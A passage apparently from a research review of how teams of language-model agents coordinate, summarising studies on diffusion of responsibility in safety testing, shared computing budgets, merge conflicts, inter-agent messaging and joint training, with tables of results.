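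The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs did. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and five or less for the other two models. A team that treats fewer patients also spends less, so catching fewer cases does not necessarily mean a lower score on a shared reward. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's choice as the standard, and the teams missed their joint optimum only if that standard is right.

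Team members were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice missed cases, or try to fix them. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people neglect a job because they assume it belongs to somebody else. The next table shows how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, averaged over the five models, and how much of that improvement disappeared when the researchers controlled for these three behaviors.

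| Arrangement | Gain in share of cases caught | Part explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 74% |
| Team with a named safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both lead and document | 32 points | 62% |

The gain from the group chat was not statistically significant. The percentages in the last column may be too high, because the language model that judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested, noticed and fixed problems also had access to each run's outcome. It had to support every judgement with a quotation, which limits this bias but does not remove it.

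Suppose nine agents share a reward that rises by 10 if at least one of them tests the program and falls by 1 for each agent that does. If nobody tests, any agent can raise the reward by 9 by testing, so this outcome is not an equilibrium and cannot be a failure of equilibrium selection. In this game, it can happen only if agents wrongly expect someone else to test, or if they follow narrow instructions.

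The game has nine equally good optima, each with a different agent as the only tester. Without a convention, the agents may fall into an equilibrium where each tests with probability 25%. Nobody then tests 7.5% of the time, several agents often test at once, and the team averages 7.0 instead of 9. With two agents, the corresponding equilibrium leaves the program untested only 1% of the time. Naming a safety lead is a convention that picks one of the nine optima.

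The experiment partly supports this reading. When Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system, the gap did not close. Naming one coder as responsible helped much more, even though every coder had permission to fix any problem they saw when all were responsible. But the researchers also observe that agents tended to stay within their assigned tasks, as their training encourages. If the manager hands out eight modules and assigns nobody to test the whole system, obedience alone can explain why nobody tests it.

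Diffusion of responsibility does not explain every gap. In a second task, teams building a news recommender let through more misinformation than single agents did, by 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing consistently explained part of this gap only for Opus 4.7. Combining a safety lead with a safety document was again the most reliable remedy.

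### Agents that serve different users

A team whose agents work for different people has no common payoff. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers each had an agent, and the agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The table gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible.

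| Model | Coordinator | Team with messages | Team without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, but an agent that holds on to budget for its own user may be doing what that user wants, even if this lowers the team's total value. A low total therefore doesn't show that the agents failed to coordinate on a shared goal.

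In a second setting, four agents had to merge code before a deadline that left too little time for everyone's changes. Teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value, and coordinators just over 90%. When Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's order of priority, they reached about 97%, even without a leader. This suggests that conflicting interests were not the main problem there, since the agents were apparently willing to give way to one another once they had a rule for who should go first.

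### What messages repair

In CooperBench, messages made it less likely that two agents would edit the same lines in conflicting ways. Such conflicts occurred in 29.4% of pairs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Agents that avoided conflicts also mentioned specific files and line numbers more often. But pairs that could exchange messages did not succeed significantly more often than pairs that could not, although some spent up to a fifth of their steps on communication.

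Khatua and colleagues explain this by distinguishing where agents edit from what they build. In one failed task, two agents agreed on exactly which lines each would change but never discussed which parameter values their code should use. Both were choices between equally good plans, and the agents settled only the first in their messages.

Teams can also fail because an agent acts before it has read its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues had personal assistants place a group order together, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request it was supposed to honour, but the message had reached its working context before it ordered in only 47–67% of cases. In plain reruns of failed orders from Opus 5 teams, agents honoured the request 45.5% of the time. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73.1%, while letting only a team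 leader check out made almost no difference (47.4%).

Direct messages between agents can make a team perform worse. In a clinic where agents booked urgent appointments for different patients, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without direct messages and 69.5% with them. The agents without messaging could still see the shared calendar and patient notes, which may have contained most of the information they needed.

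### Training language-model teams together

Some successful pairs in CooperBench divided the work explicitly and confirmed the division before they started. Khatua and colleagues expect that rewarding agents for joint success would make this behaviour more common, but they did not test this. Qu and colleagues trained pairs of small language models together, but on mathematics problems that each model could attempt alone. The models' gains are therefore weak evidence about teams whose members depend on each other's work.

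Joint training could also bring back relative overgeneralization. Suppose an agent can call a function that its partner has promised to write, which works only if the partner writes it. The agent can also write its own version, which works half the time because the two versions may clash. Relying on the partner is better only if the partner keeps its promise more than half the time. Early in training, when partners are still unreliable, agents rewarded for team success would learn to duplicate each other's work, even if the best plan is for each to rely on the other.
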